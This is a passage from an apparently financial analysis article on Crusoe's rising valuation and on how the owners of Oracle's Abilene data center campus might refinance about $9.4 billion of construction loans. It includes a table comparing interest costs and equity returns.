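Crusoe, which built Oracle's flagship data center, rose in value from just over $10 billion in October 2025 to about $30.9 billion in September 2026, while Oracle's share price fell by half. The later valuation includes $3.9 billion of cash raised in that round. Without it, investors valued the business at about $27 billion, more than two and a half times as much as 11 months earlier. The investment firms Valor Equity Partners and Mubadala helped lead both rounds, according to Bloomberg and TechSpot.

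This does not mean that shareholders considered Oracle's leases safer than the banks did, because they were investing in the whole company. The eight buildings for Oracle account for only about a fifth of the more than 6 GW that Crusoe had under contract by September. Its other tenants include Microsoft and Meta, which have much stronger credit than Oracle. Crusoe is also developing Spark, a small data center that it builds in a factory and delivers by truck. Spark is mainly for running finished models, and Lochmiller said that for this work "You don't actually need an Abilene".

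Shareholders also have more to gain than lenders. If Crusoe becomes ten times as valuable, its shareholders make ten times their money, while JPMorgan receives the same interest. A lender therefore worries more about what could go wrong with the tenant, while a shareholder can accept that risk for a chance at a large profit.

### What happens to the Abilene loans next

JPMorgan and the other lenders made the Abilene loans to cover construction, which was almost complete in November 2026. The owners had not announced a refinancing by early December. If the Abilene loans have the same terms as Vantage's, they fall due in January and May 2029, and the owners could extend both until 2031.

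They have three main ways to replace the loans:

- **Bonds.** The joint venture could sell bonds secured on the buildings and the lease, as the owners of the Michigan campus did. Abilene's bonds would probably have to be shorter than Michigan's 19.5 years, because Oracle's lease at Abilene lasts only 15.
- **Securitization.** A new company would take over the right to the rent and issue bonds in layers. For example, it could issue $6 billion of senior bonds, which the rent pays first, and $3.4 billion of junior bonds, which pay more interest but take losses first. This works best with many tenants. At Abilene, every layer would depend on Oracle.
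- **Private placement.** A few insurers or pension funds could buy the debt directly and negotiate the terms with the owners. The public might not learn the interest rate, or even that the sale had happened.

Recent deals give an idea of the cost. In June 2026 the developer Cipher Digital was selling $810 million of junk bonds at a 6.25% yield to build a data center in West Texas (Stanciuc, 2026, *Cipher Digital raises $810 million in junk bonds*). Amazon has leased that building for 15 years. The table applies this rate and two others to Abilene's $9.4 billion, again assuming rent of $1,125 million a year.

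| Comparable debt | Interest rate | Interest per year | Left from the rent | Return on $5.6 billion of equity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cipher's bonds (Amazon as tenant) | 6.25% | $588 million | $537 million | 9.6% |
| Michigan bonds (Oracle as tenant) | 7.5% | $705 million | $420 million | 7.5% |
| Oracle's own bonds due in 2037 | 8.0% | $752 million | $373 million | 6.7% |

A little-known developer leasing to Amazon could borrow more cheaply than Oracle itself could five months later. The rates at the bottom of the table are probably the better guide for Abilene, although finished buildings are safer than a construction site.

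Paying both interest and principal over 14 years at 7.5% would still take about $1.1 billion a year, nearly all the assumed rent. If the owners repaid only part of the principal, the new lenders would depend on the buildings' value after Oracle's lease ends. Owners of finished data centers often refinance to take out some of their equity, but at these rates these owners would struggle to borrow more than they owe now, so they might not be able to take out any.

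Oracle's rent at Abilene may be higher than assumed. Once bondholders of the Michigan campus start receiving principal, equal payments would total about $1.7 billion a year, or 10.6% of what that campus cost. Oracle's rent there presumably has to cover at least that much. The assumed rent at Abilene is 7.5% of the project's cost. If Oracle pays 10%, the rent would be $1.5 billion a year, enough to repay all the debt before the lease ends and leave the owners almost $400 million a year.

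The banks also have a reason to want a refinancing soon, because if bond investors or insurers took over the $9.4 billion, JPMorgan and the other lenders would have room under their limits to lend against Oracle's rent again.
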